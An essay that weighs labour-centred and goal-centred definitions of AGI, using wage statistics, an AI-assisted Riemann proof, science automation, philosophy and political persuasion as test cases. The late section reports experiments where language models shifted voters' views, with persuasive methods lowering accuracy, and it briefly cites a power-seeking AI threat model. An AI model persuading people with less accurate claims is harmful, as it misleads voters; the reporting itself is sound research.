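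Todd argues that AI would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter if you would prefer to hire an AI over a person for almost any job, and that this was clearly not the case. But "almost any" is a much higher standard than the charter's "most", which could mean 51%. Todd's conclusion was probably right by either standard, but a reader who took the charter literally would want to know the share of jobs for which AI had become the better choice.

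Some people reply that the models are already intelligent enough and only need better software around them. Todd answers that some of the failures look like missing skills, and that if the right software doesn't exist yet, neither does AGI. His second point fits both definitions, since both are about what a system can get done. It would also count in Astra's favour, because customers can already use OpenAI's memory features.

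Todd would rather replace AGI with more specific milestones, such as AI that can automate coding, do most remote work at the cost of a skilled person, or produce its own chips and solar panels. Todd gave a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research would arrive before 2029. A company could test that claim by giving AI its research projects for a year. Todd still sees a reason to care about general human-level ability, because AI with narrower abilities than people makes workers more productive, while AI that can do almost everything is more like a large increase in the number of workers.

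### Scoring the definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones compared several families of definition by how well the public could use them to settle whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones scored each family low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it sets a test that a system could fail, requires breadth, states the role of autonomy, specifies the standard for comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time. OpenAI's charter represents the economic family.

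| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at many mental tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
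| Efficient learning of new skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The charter's partial scores come mostly from the gaps in its wording described earlier. The charter also mentions autonomy but gives no condition that a judge could check.

Aguilera Briones applied the definitions to the common recent claim that AI was already AGI because it beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Only the loosest definition could support the claim. The tests of mental abilities and of learning did not support it, and Levels of AGI had placed the systems below "Competent". Under the economic definition, the claim was "indeterminate" without evidence that AI could replace labour on a broad scale.

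This evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so it does not settle the claim for Astra. Judging that claim should not require waiting for mass unemployment, since a fair trial in a large sample of jobs would also be evidence. "Indeterminate" seems the right word for a version of the charter limited to desk work, because such trials are missing. The word is too cautious if physical work counts, because AI without capable and affordable robots clearly can't do most work.

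Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same scores. A second judge might reasonably give the charter a high score for autonomy because it contains the words "highly autonomous", or a low one because it never explains them. The ten-abilities test's lead over the charter is less sensitive to such disagreements. The test scores at least as well on every criterion and better on three, so changing a single score would not reverse the order.

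A high score doesn't make a definition the best for every purpose. Aguilera Briones designed the criteria for public verdicts and says that forecasting, or an early warning of danger, would need different priorities. A forecaster might prefer the charter because it concerns jobs, even though a test of memory and reasoning is easier to mark. A safety official might accept a definition that causes some false alarms because a late warning would be worse.

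Aguilera Briones did not score the goal-centred definition, though Chollet's is related to it. Under the same rules, the goal-centred definition would probably do well on breadth, because it requires success in situations the system was not prepared for. It would do badly on stability unless somebody fixed the situations, or at least a method for drawing them at random, before seeing the results. The labour-centred definition has the advantage on stability, because official statistics already list occupations and their wages, and neither OpenAI nor its critics wrote that list to judge Astra.

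## Science and philosophy: work whose importance wages may not show

The labour-centred definition gives almost no weight to some famous kinds of work if importance is measured by official wage statistics. Mathematics is one example, because a society can prize it and still employ very few mathematicians.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists about 155.5 million American jobs in May 2025, with an average wage of $69,770. Together they paid about $10.85 trillion a year.

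| Occupation | Jobs | Average wage | Total wages | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 2,030 | $129,260 | $262 million | 0.0024% |
| Physicists | 20,430 | $171,180 | $3.5 billion | 0.032% |
| College mathematics teachers | 47,670 | $91,550 | $4.4 billion | 0.040% |
| College physics teachers | 13,090 | $111,460 | $1.5 billion | 0.013% |
| College philosophy and religion teachers | 20,460 | $92,040 | $1.9 billion | 0.017% |

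The five occupations together account for about a tenth of 1% of American wages. If AI could already do jobs that account for 49.9% of wages, learning these five as well would take it just past half. From any lower starting point, they would make no practical difference. To get from 40% to 50% through occupations the size of mathematics, AI would have to master more than 4,000 of them, and the Bureau lists only about 830 occupations in total.

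Fast food and counter workers together earn about 1.2% of all wages, nearly 480 times the total for mathematicians. All jobs in the life, physical and social sciences, including technicians, account for only 1.3%, which is less than the one scientist's share in the hypothetical economy of 100 workers. The figures omit self-employed people and may list some people who do mathematics under other job titles, but neither gap is likely to change these comparisons much.

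Mathematics has a small wage bill partly because people can share its results. A cook has to make a new meal for each customer, but once someone proves a theorem, everyone can use it for free. The mathematician's employer can't charge all those users, so it has little reason to hire more mathematicians. Economists call such unpaid benefits positive externalities. A wage measures roughly what one more worker is worth to an employer, which may be far below what the work is worth to everyone else.

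A forecaster could try to correct for this by giving mathematics extra weight. If every dollar of mathematicians' pay brought a hundred dollars of benefit, their share would rise from 0.0024% to 0.24%. At a thousand dollars of benefit, it would be about 2.4%, still below the 3.2% of wages that registered nurses earn. So a forecaster who thinks mathematics is crucial probably can't reflect its importance by adjusting its weight, and would do better to forecast it separately.

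### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open conjecture in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a statement about where a certain function equals zero, but it also has consequences for prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, which are divisible only by themselves and 1. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula estimates that count with an error of only 38,263. The hypothesis implies that, as we count primes below larger and larger numbers, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. The square root of a trillion is a million.

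Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its library certified the proof the next day, after running it through several independent checkers. Formal proofs show that two of those checkers cannot accept an incorrect proof.

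Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year. The result also matters well beyond prime numbers because many other results hold only if the hypothesis is true, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. In October OpenAI had announced a weaker version, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had not expected to see in a lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

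Under the labour-centred definition, the proof represents almost no progress. Even if it meant that AI could do every mathematician's job, AI's coverage of work, measured by wages, would rise by only 0.0024 percentage points. The proof doesn't quite show that AI can do the whole job. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests a good deal of joint work before then, and mathematicians are also paid to advise engineers and to decide which questions are worth a year of effort. The official prize for the proof is $1 million, less than eight years' pay for an average American mathematician.

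The proof counts for more under the goal-centred definition, because people had tried to reach this goal for 167 years and nobody had a method that worked. But it is only one kind of goal. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check each attempt immediately and with little effort, so an AI can fail thousands of times, whereas a wedding planner gets one attempt. In Legg and Hutter's formula, too, proving a particular theorem would be one environment among infinitely many.

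A very large achievement can therefore count for little under either definition, because both combine results across a wide range of work or goals. That is reasonable for *general* intelligence, but less helpful to someone who worries about a single extreme ability and won't be reassured that Claude can't run a shop. According to Understanding AI, Yudkowsky responded to the proof by recalling that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

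It is also unclear how far the proof puts AI ahead of people. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a draft proof of the same hypothesis, about 900 pages long and written without AI. They were still checking it when Alpöge's came out. If Masullo's proof is correct, AI will have matched the best human in the world at this task, but it won't have done something no human could. Matching the best human is still far more than any common definition of AGI requires.

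### Automating science

Some forecasters use a separate milestone for science. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) proposed PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a single system or a collection of systems.

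Karnofsky was trying to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky thinks this doesn't require AGI. AI that could do research but couldn't cut hair or run a restaurant would be enough, because research improves the AI itself and the other tools people use.

Economic growth today depends partly on the number of researchers, and raising and training more of them takes decades. Adding AI researchers would require only more computers, which a richer economy can buy quickly. Suppose an economy takes 20 years to double in size, and AI then takes over all of its research. If the larger economy pays for twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling needs the same amount of research as the last, it takes only ten years. The one after that takes five, then two and a half. Infinitely many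 doublings would fit into 40 years, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the growth.

Growth would probably slow because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If each doubling needed twice as much research as the one before, the added AI researchers would only offset the added difficulty, and every doubling would take 20 years. The case for singling out science therefore depends heavily on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. It also depends on AI doing everything that research requires. If people still had to build the laboratories, the number of builders would soon limit growth.

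The research group Epoch AI estimates that employers pay for roughly 20 times as much labour overall as research labour. An AI that did all the research and nothing else would therefore have a task coverage of about 5%. It might also fail the goal-centred definition, since PASTA could consist of many specialised programs, each useless outside its own field. Yet it could change the world more than an AI that did 60% of existing jobs and never discovered anything. Of the labour-centred versions described earlier, only the Future Fund's would clearly allow for this, because it considers the size of the transformation as well as the number of jobs.

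### Could AI have found general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of scientific originality, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity by itself. Albert Einstein completed this theory in 1915, explaining gravity as the curving of space and time. Hassabis said an AI able to do the same "would be AGI".

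heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis thinks solving an equation or a conjecture is not enough, and that AI has to produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't meet that standard, because Riemann supplied the conjecture.

But the line between solving and inventing isn't always sharp. In March 2026 Tao said mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or an unnoticed connection between fields. If the proof contains anything like that, Claude may have done some of the inventing that Hassabis has in mind. According to Understanding AI, the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Alpöge, who reports that the work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, released the proof before mastering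 all the mathematics around it.

A great merit of Hassabis's test is that examiners could mark the answer. By 1911, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. General relativity accounts for the difference. An AI that proposed a new theory could check it against Mercury's orbit without knowing Einstein's later work.

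The test would be hard to run fairly. A single modern preface in a scanned Victorian textbook could reveal the answer. People had also written far less by 1911 than today's models learn from, so an AI might fail simply because it had too little training data. But Einstein had already published some of the crucial ideas by then, including the prediction that gravity bends light, so the AI would start with part of the answer. And an examiner who asked for a better theory of gravity would be giving a large hint, since few physicists in 1911 were looking for one.

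The standard is also extremely high. As with Suleyman's $1 million test, failing wouldn't show whether an AI had reached ordinary human level, because every physicist of 1911 except Einstein and perhaps one or two others would have failed too. One success wouldn't be conclusive either. A better version might use 20 discoveries from different sciences and periods, and compare how many the AI made with how many a group of trained scientists had made in the same time.

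This is an appealing test of the goal-centred kind because it requires solving a problem that nobody has explained how to solve. It has no obvious place in the labour-centred definition, because a measure weighted by wages would have counted Einstein's job as a professor in Prague in 1911 like any other professor's.

### How much is research worth?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think forecasters pay too much attention to research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they accept that an AI that did all research and development (R&D) and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they deny that research would be the most valuable use of such an AI.

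American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Around half of that growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points to private research and estimate that public research added about the same amount, so research accounts for about a fifth of the growth. Much of the remainder came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

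They also estimate that 10% more labour of all kinds would raise output by about 6%, while 10% more research would raise it by a little over 1%. They argue that the way to produce the most value is to automate ordinary labour, because the economy spends the most on it.

The same figures can support a milder form of the opposing view. The economy as a whole uses about 20 times as much labour as research does, so adding 10% to research labour would cost about a twentieth as much as adding 10% to all labour. Per dollar, the extra research would add about four times as much output. The real advantage is probably smaller, because research also needs equipment. This still suggests that wages understate the value of research, but by far less than the factor of a thousand that mathematics would need to rival nursing.

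In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil did not find it very plausible that researchers create enormous benefits nobody pays them for. Barnett added that it wouldn't change much if they did, because an AI company earns nothing from benefits it can't charge for and would still use most of its computers for work that customers pay for. This is a good argument about what companies will do, but it doesn't apply to governments or charities, which could fund the research because companies won't.

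Erdil also doubted that automating mathematics would lead to a wave of inventions. New technologies may all depend on mathematics, but they probably depend on hundreds of other things too. If mathematics takes up 2% of the time needed to develop a new battery, doing it instantly would save only that 2%.

Research jobs also require more than abstract reasoning. Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks that an official occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will be able to do most other jobs too, so broad automation should come before automated science. OpenAI reported that its own research agents wrote some kinds of code successfully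 only a quarter of the time, which fits this argument even for research done entirely on computers.

A laboratory can benefit from AI without automating a whole job. It could let AI choose the experiments and pay people to handle the samples. Research can also tolerate more failures than most work. A drug company can have an excellent year with one brilliant idea and a hundred bad ones, but a nurse has to give the right dose nearly every time. Both points suggest that AI could speed up science a good deal before it can do most jobs, although they don't show that it could take over science completely.

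AI research is a special case, because better AI could do the next round of research. Erdil and Barnett accept that if researchers' effort were all that mattered, AI might be about as likely as not to keep improving its own software at an accelerating rate. But they think progress also depends on experiments, which need chips. In American manufacturing, equipment can replace workers only up to a point. If researchers' effort can replace experiments no more easily than equipment replaces workers, the acceleration would stop before software became ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how closely AI research resembles manufacturing in this way.

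The Riemann proof doesn't settle the dispute. Erdil had already said in the podcast that AI was improving much faster at mathematics than at carrying out ordinary plans, and a proof by an AI that still can't do most jobs fits that pattern. Erdil also admitted to having underestimated progress in mathematics, but had changed forecasts more because AI companies' revenue grew faster than expected. Someone waiting for PASTA would give more weight to the theorem than to the revenue.

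Treating research as a twentieth of all work probably does little harm to a forecast covering a year or two, but it could badly distort one covering decades. Research that adds 0.4% a year makes an economy about 10% larger after 25 years. If AI raised that contribution to 4% a year, the economy would be about 2.7 times as large after the same period. Dollar figures also leave out part of the benefit, since most patients would value a cure for their cancer far above its price.

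### Philosophy without an answer key

Physicists can test a theory against observations of Mercury's orbit, and mathematicians can check a proof with the proof-checking software Lean, but philosophers have no comparable way to find out whether a theory of justice is right. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has argued for years that this could leave AI much weaker at philosophy than at science.

The argument is that AI improves more easily at tasks where results can be checked quickly. A chess game has a clear result within minutes, and a coding agent can run its code to find what breaks. Developers can repeat such tasks millions of times and reinforce whatever worked. A philosopher's argument can't be checked as quickly. Critics may need decades to find a flaw in it, and other philosophers may then deny that it is a flaw. Developers could ask people to rate an AI's arguments instead, but that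 would train the AI to write arguments people find convincing, which may not be the same as good ones. Science and technology could then advance quickly while AI offered little reliable help in deciding how to use them.

More raters would solve only part of this problem. If each rater picks the better of two arguments 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 raters would be right about 98% of the time. But adding raters wouldn't help if they all shared the same mistaken belief. For example, Aristotle defended slavery, and a panel of Greek citizens would probably have rated his argument highly.

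*AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, a 2024 forum post, notes that Dai has therefore long urged researchers to work on metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophers are doing when they make progress and how anyone can tell. With a good answer, developers would at least know what to train an AI to do. The post suggests some cruder measures in the meantime. Developers could include difficult philosophical questions in training, so that an AI doesn't first meet them when a lot depends on its answer. They could also teach it to recognise subjects where data are scarce and everything rests on intuition, and to leave those to people. That seems prudent, although people would have no way to check their answers either.

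Dai's argument makes a lag likely, but not certain. Humans learned to do philosophy without quick feedback, presumably by using abilities they had developed for other purposes. An AI that learns to notice hidden assumptions in mathematics might also notice them in ethics. Some parts of philosophy, such as formal logic, also have standards nearly as strict as those of mathematics. The lag is most likely on questions where philosophers can't even agree on what would count as an answer.

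### What philosophical work earns

Under the labour-centred definition, teaching philosophy and religion counts for 0.017% of all work. Even that figure overstates philosophy's share, because it includes teachers of religion and a lot of paid lecturing and marking. An AI that could explain Kant clearly to first-year students and grade their essays fairly would get nearly all the credit for the job, even if it never had a new philosophical thought.

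Defenders of the economic definition can reply that philosophy earns money indirectly. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell developed modern logic to find out what mathematics rests on. Alan Turing built on that tradition in 1936 when he worked out what it means to compute something, and his answer became part of the foundation of computer science. Software developers together now earn about 2.3% of total American wages, more than 130 times the share earned by teachers of philosophy and religion.

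This reply shows that philosophy can be valuable, but not that wages measure its value. The pay went to other people, in another country and another century. The coverage formula would give full credit to an AI that could write software but not invent logic, and almost none to an AI that could only invent logic. The example is also a favorable one, because most philosophical work has never led to an industry, and nobody could have picked out the valuable part in advance.

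Another reply is that many ordinary jobs already include some philosophy. A doctor may have to decide whether a patient with dementia understands a treatment well enough to refuse it, which requires some idea of what understanding is as well as knowledge of the medical facts. An AI that couldn't handle such cases wouldn't get credit for being a doctor, because the coverage formula scores whole jobs. The formula therefore accounts fairly well for the everyday use of philosophical judgement, but not for questions that no job requires anyone to answer.

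### Goals taken as given

The goal-centred definition doesn't depend on wages, but it doesn't measure whether a goal is worthwhile. Legg and Hutter's formula builds a goal into the rewards of every environment, and Yudkowsky's optimisation power takes the agent's preferences as given. Suppose one agent wants to end malaria and another wants to collect bottle tops. If each achieves an outcome that ranks equally high among the possible outcomes by its own preferences, they have the same optimisation power.

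Whether this is a fault depends on an old dispute. David Hume argued that reason can show people how to get what they want but can't, by itself, give them anything to want. If Hume was right, choosing final goals isn't a task for intelligence, and a definition loses nothing by leaving it out. Other philosophers think careful reflection can reveal that some goals are better than others. If they are right, an agent that spends its life on bottle tops could have worked out that other goals are better, yet it can still fully meet the goal-centred definition.

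Part of the gap closes because, in practice, people rarely state their goals precisely, so an agent often has to work out what a word means before it can act. Suppose a parent's will leaves $300,000 to two children, and the parent has asked the executor to treat them equally. One child needs $100,000 of medical care. The executor could give each child $150,000, or give that child $200,000 and the other $100,000, so that both have the same amount left after the care. Arithmetic can't settle which division treats them equally, and legal rules may not either. An executor who can't think clearly about equality may fail to do what the parent wanted.

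New technology creates more cases that a rule's author did not foresee. If a company's founder left instructions that only "people" may sit on its board, somebody may have to decide whether an AI counts. Someone who has thought about why the founder made the rule will decide better than someone who has memorised how courts applied it. Under the goal-centred definition, success in unfamiliar situations counts towards general intelligence, so this sort of reasoning should count too, even though a test that used only video games and vending machines would not measure it.

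Working out what somebody meant is different from judging whether they should want it. An excellent executor, for example, might carry out a spiteful will perfectly. Testers could make that judgement a goal by asking an AI to find out which aims are worth having, but they would then have to mark its answers, and Dai's problem would return. Sarma and colleagues' stricter definition of AGI, which requires a system to form its own goals, doesn't help much, since an agent that forms its own goals can form bad ones.

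### AI's philosophical work so far

Nobody has published anything in philosophy comparable to the certificate for the Riemann proof, and evidence about AI's philosophical abilities is limited. The forum post from early 2024 described language models as quite bad at decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. Models have improved so much since then that the post is only weak evidence about current ones.

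In February 2026, Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that ChatGPT Pro had enormously improved his work in formal analytic philosophy. He said it had let him write parts of a new theory in mathematical form, which would otherwise have been beyond his training.

The theory belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different people, or different numbers of them. One simple approach is to add up everyone's wellbeing, but this has a result that many philosophers find repugnant. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each total one trillion, so by this measure two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, would be twice as good. On MacAskill's "saturation view", variety has value in itself, and further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value.

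In a simplified version of MacAskill's theory, the first life of a given kind counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/4, and so on. Ten lives of different kinds are then worth 10, while a million identical ones are worth less than 2. The full theory has to deal with harder cases, such as lives that are similar but not identical and universes that contain infinitely many people. An AI that is good at mathematics can help a great deal in finding a formula that handles all of these cases without contradicting itself.

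MacAskill had to supply the idea that variety matters, because proving that a formula is consistent doesn't show this. He also had to decide which consequences were acceptable. His experience fits Dai's argument quite well, since the AI helped most where an answer can be checked. But this is one philosopher's description of his own work. A stronger test would have philosophers judge new arguments without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them, then check which ones other philosophers still used ten years later.

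Hundreds of millions of people already ask AI about personal matters, including how to treat others, as Wiblin notes. They evidently find the advice useful, but it may not be wise. MacAskill expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI. He also thinks nobody yet knows what an ideal future would look like, and he points out that philosophers' utopias soon start to look dystopian. He would rather get society into a state where it can keep correcting its course, and leave the final destination open. An AI that helped with this would need to notice when its users' goals were mistaken. Employers seldom pay for that ability, and measuring success at given goals doesn't test it.

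## Politics: persuasion, authority and jobs reserved for humans

Wages are an even worse measure of the importance of politics than of mathematics. The 535 voting members of the US Congress, most of whom earn $174,000 a year, are paid about $93 million in total. That is 0.0009% of American wages, and about a third of the total for mathematicians. Yet Congress sets the rules for roughly $7 trillion of federal spending a year, about $75,000 for every dollar its members are paid. Politicians' salaries don't match their relative influence either. The prime minister of Singapore earns several times as much as the president of the United States, who has more influence.

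Being able to do the work of every member of Congress would therefore barely change an AI's task coverage. The AI also couldn't legally take the job, because the US Constitution requires members of the House of Representatives to have been citizens for seven years, and an AI can't be a citizen.

### What the jury instruction removes

If a definition requires AI to do *every* task, a single job that the law reserves for humans could postpone the milestone forever. Grace and colleagues avoid this problem with an instruction to ignore purely human advantages, such as being eligible for a jury. The instruction dates back to the 2016 survey, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) shows.

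Excluding what is reserved for humans removes aspects of tasks, not whole jobs. A juror has to be eligible, but also has to follow the evidence, judge whether a witness is lying and argue with the other jurors. Only eligibility is excluded, so AI still has to do the rest better than people.

It can be hard to tell where the human advantage ends. For example, AI might be able to do part of a legislator's 50-hour work week better and more cheaply.

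| Activity | Hours | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and drafting bills | 20 | Yes |
| Answering voters' letters | 10 | Yes |
| Bargaining with colleagues | 15 | No |
| Voting in the chamber | 5 | No, because the law forbids it |

AI covers 30 of the 50 hours, or 60%. If the forecaster leaves out the voting, it covers 30 of 45, or 67%. The bargaining still counts, even though colleagues bargain with a legislator partly because the legislator has a vote, because it also takes skill that the AI in this example lacks. Leaving it out too would raise AI's share to 100%.

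Trust raises a similar difficulty. If voters would prefer a human however well an AI governed, that preference is a human advantage, which the instruction removes. But their distrust should count against the AI if it keeps making promises it can't fulfil. Voters may have both reasons. Researchers could separate them to some extent by hiding who did the work, for example by letting AI draft half of a senator's replies to voters and comparing the complaints about each half.

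The instruction matters a lot for HLMI, which requires coverage of 1, but very little for definitions that require only "most" work. It may also have affected what respondents thought about. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name one of the last occupations that would become automatable, 91 answers were in computing and mathematics and 77 in science. Management, the official category that includes legislators, came fourth with 49.

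Anyone forecasting employment should add the reserved jobs back in, because a law requiring every nurse and teacher to be human would keep millions of people in work.

### Was Stalin the most intelligent person ever?

The goal-centred definition gives politics more weight, since winning an election or getting a law passed achieves a goal. But it may give politicians too much credit for intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the point and adds that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

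Patel thinks powerful political leaders are competent and clever, but their power comes mostly from the authority and trust to make large numbers of people work with them. A president can give orders because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Skill at abstract reasoning seems to matter much less, since "the physicists are not running the world." Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract reasoning skill than with height.

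The objection confuses two meanings of intelligence. One is individual cognitive ability, such as reasoning, learning and remembering. The other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which includes the first but also depends on tools, institutions and other people. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, and may even have shrunk a little, yet people can now send a spacecraft to the moon. Almost all of that increase in ability came from outside the individual brain. Stalin could have been extraordinary at achieving goals with only fairly good cognitive ability.

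Forecasters disagree about how much an AI's ability to achieve goals in the world depends on its reasoning. Those who think it depends almost entirely on reasoning expect an AI with superhuman reasoning to become powerful quickly, while those who think factories, laws and alliances matter just as much expect the same AI to spend years acquiring them.

### Comparing agents from equal starts

One reply to Patel is to treat authority as a resource, like money, and compare agents who start with the same amount. Yudkowsky's proposal to divide optimisation power by resources had a similar purpose. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't need this correction, because it already places every agent in the same environments. Stalin's office, secret police and army would be part of the environment, so Stalin and every other agent would be scored both with and without them.

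Suppose two politicians each try to get a law passed, first as president and then as an unknown town councillor.

| | Chance of success as president | Chance of success as councillor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary politician | 70% | 1% |
| Brilliant politician | 80% | 5% |

If an ordinary politician happens to be president and a brilliant one is a councillor, an observer who sees success rates of 70% and 5% will wrongly conclude that the ordinary politician is more capable, even though the brilliant one does better in either job from the same starting position.

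This reply works well against the example of a monarch who inherits a throne, but less well against Stalin, a cobbler's son who had to win his authority. Winning it was an achievement, so a fair comparison would have to start much earlier and include all the other people who wanted power and had no more of it than he did.

Even then, the most able person may not win. Suppose a million people compete for one position, and 1,000 of them are so skilled that each has ten times an ordinary person's chance. The skilled group has 10,000 shares of the total chance and everyone else has 999,000, so the probability that a skilled person wins is only about 1%. A reader of Patel's essay similarly argued that intelligence can be a strong input to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent.

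A person and an AI can't easily run for office on equal terms, because nobody can make an AI a citizen who grew up in the constituency. A test could avoid this problem by having both advise candidates instead of running. An AI could advise candidates in 100 council elections, and experienced human consultants could advise similar candidates with the same budgets in 100 others. All the candidates would be human, so a difference in seats won would mostly reflect the quality of the advice.

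### Measuring groups

Patel prefers to look at groups and, citing the economist Garett Jones, argues that a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does, although a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income. The explanation is that intelligence has spillovers, because more intelligent societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects such as making semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but Britain had many inventors like him, and their work helped it build an empire.

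The stronger correlation between countries is weaker evidence for spillovers than it seems, because averaging removes individual luck. If income depended on ability plus a lot of luck, with no spillovers at all, ability would predict one person's income poorly but the average income of ten million people well. The influence could also run the other way, since rich countries have better schools and less childhood disease, both of which raise test scores.

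Groups are still the right thing to measure for many political questions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and corporations, and that AI systems could form groups too. A reply to Patel's essay imagines thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI pursuing the same aims, each with the abstract understanding of a great physicist and the social instincts of a successful politician. Among humans, those talents usually belong to different people, who have to find each other and agree on a plan. Imas and colleagues distinguish competence from coordination, which implies that the copies' talents don't settle whether they would work together well.

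Comparisons between groups still need equal starting conditions. The Soviet Union achieved more than Luxembourg partly because it had hundreds of times as many people. A test comparing the abilities of a group of AI agents and a human organisation should likewise give both similar money and legal rights. But someone predicting which of them will win should account for the real inequalities between them.

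### How well AI persuades

Persuasion is the political skill that researchers have measured best. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

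A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted people's views by almost 12 points in conversations that typically lasted about nine minutes. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

A campaign might not need the largest AI. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9 by generating at least a dozen replies at each turn and choosing the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

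Giving the model information about the individual listener, which many people fear will let AI manipulate them, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. "Deep canvassing", in which a campaigner listens without judging and exchanges personal stories, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

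In a second large experiment, reported in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI about the 2024 presidential election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the AI argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of messages. Support for the candidate it argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. Conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs had effects of more than 10 points, perhaps because people are easier to persuade on a subject they have thought less about.

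Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, so even the smaller effect is large for a campaign. But advertisements reach people who never asked for them. According to Nature Asia (2025), these participants had agreed to take part and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Suppose one voter in ten agreed to such a conversation, and a 3-point rise in support meant 3 more votes per 100 people who had one. The election result would shift by 0.3 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close race.

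### AI against champion debaters

The two 2025 experiments left open whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several frontier models with people on ten British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000.

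| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

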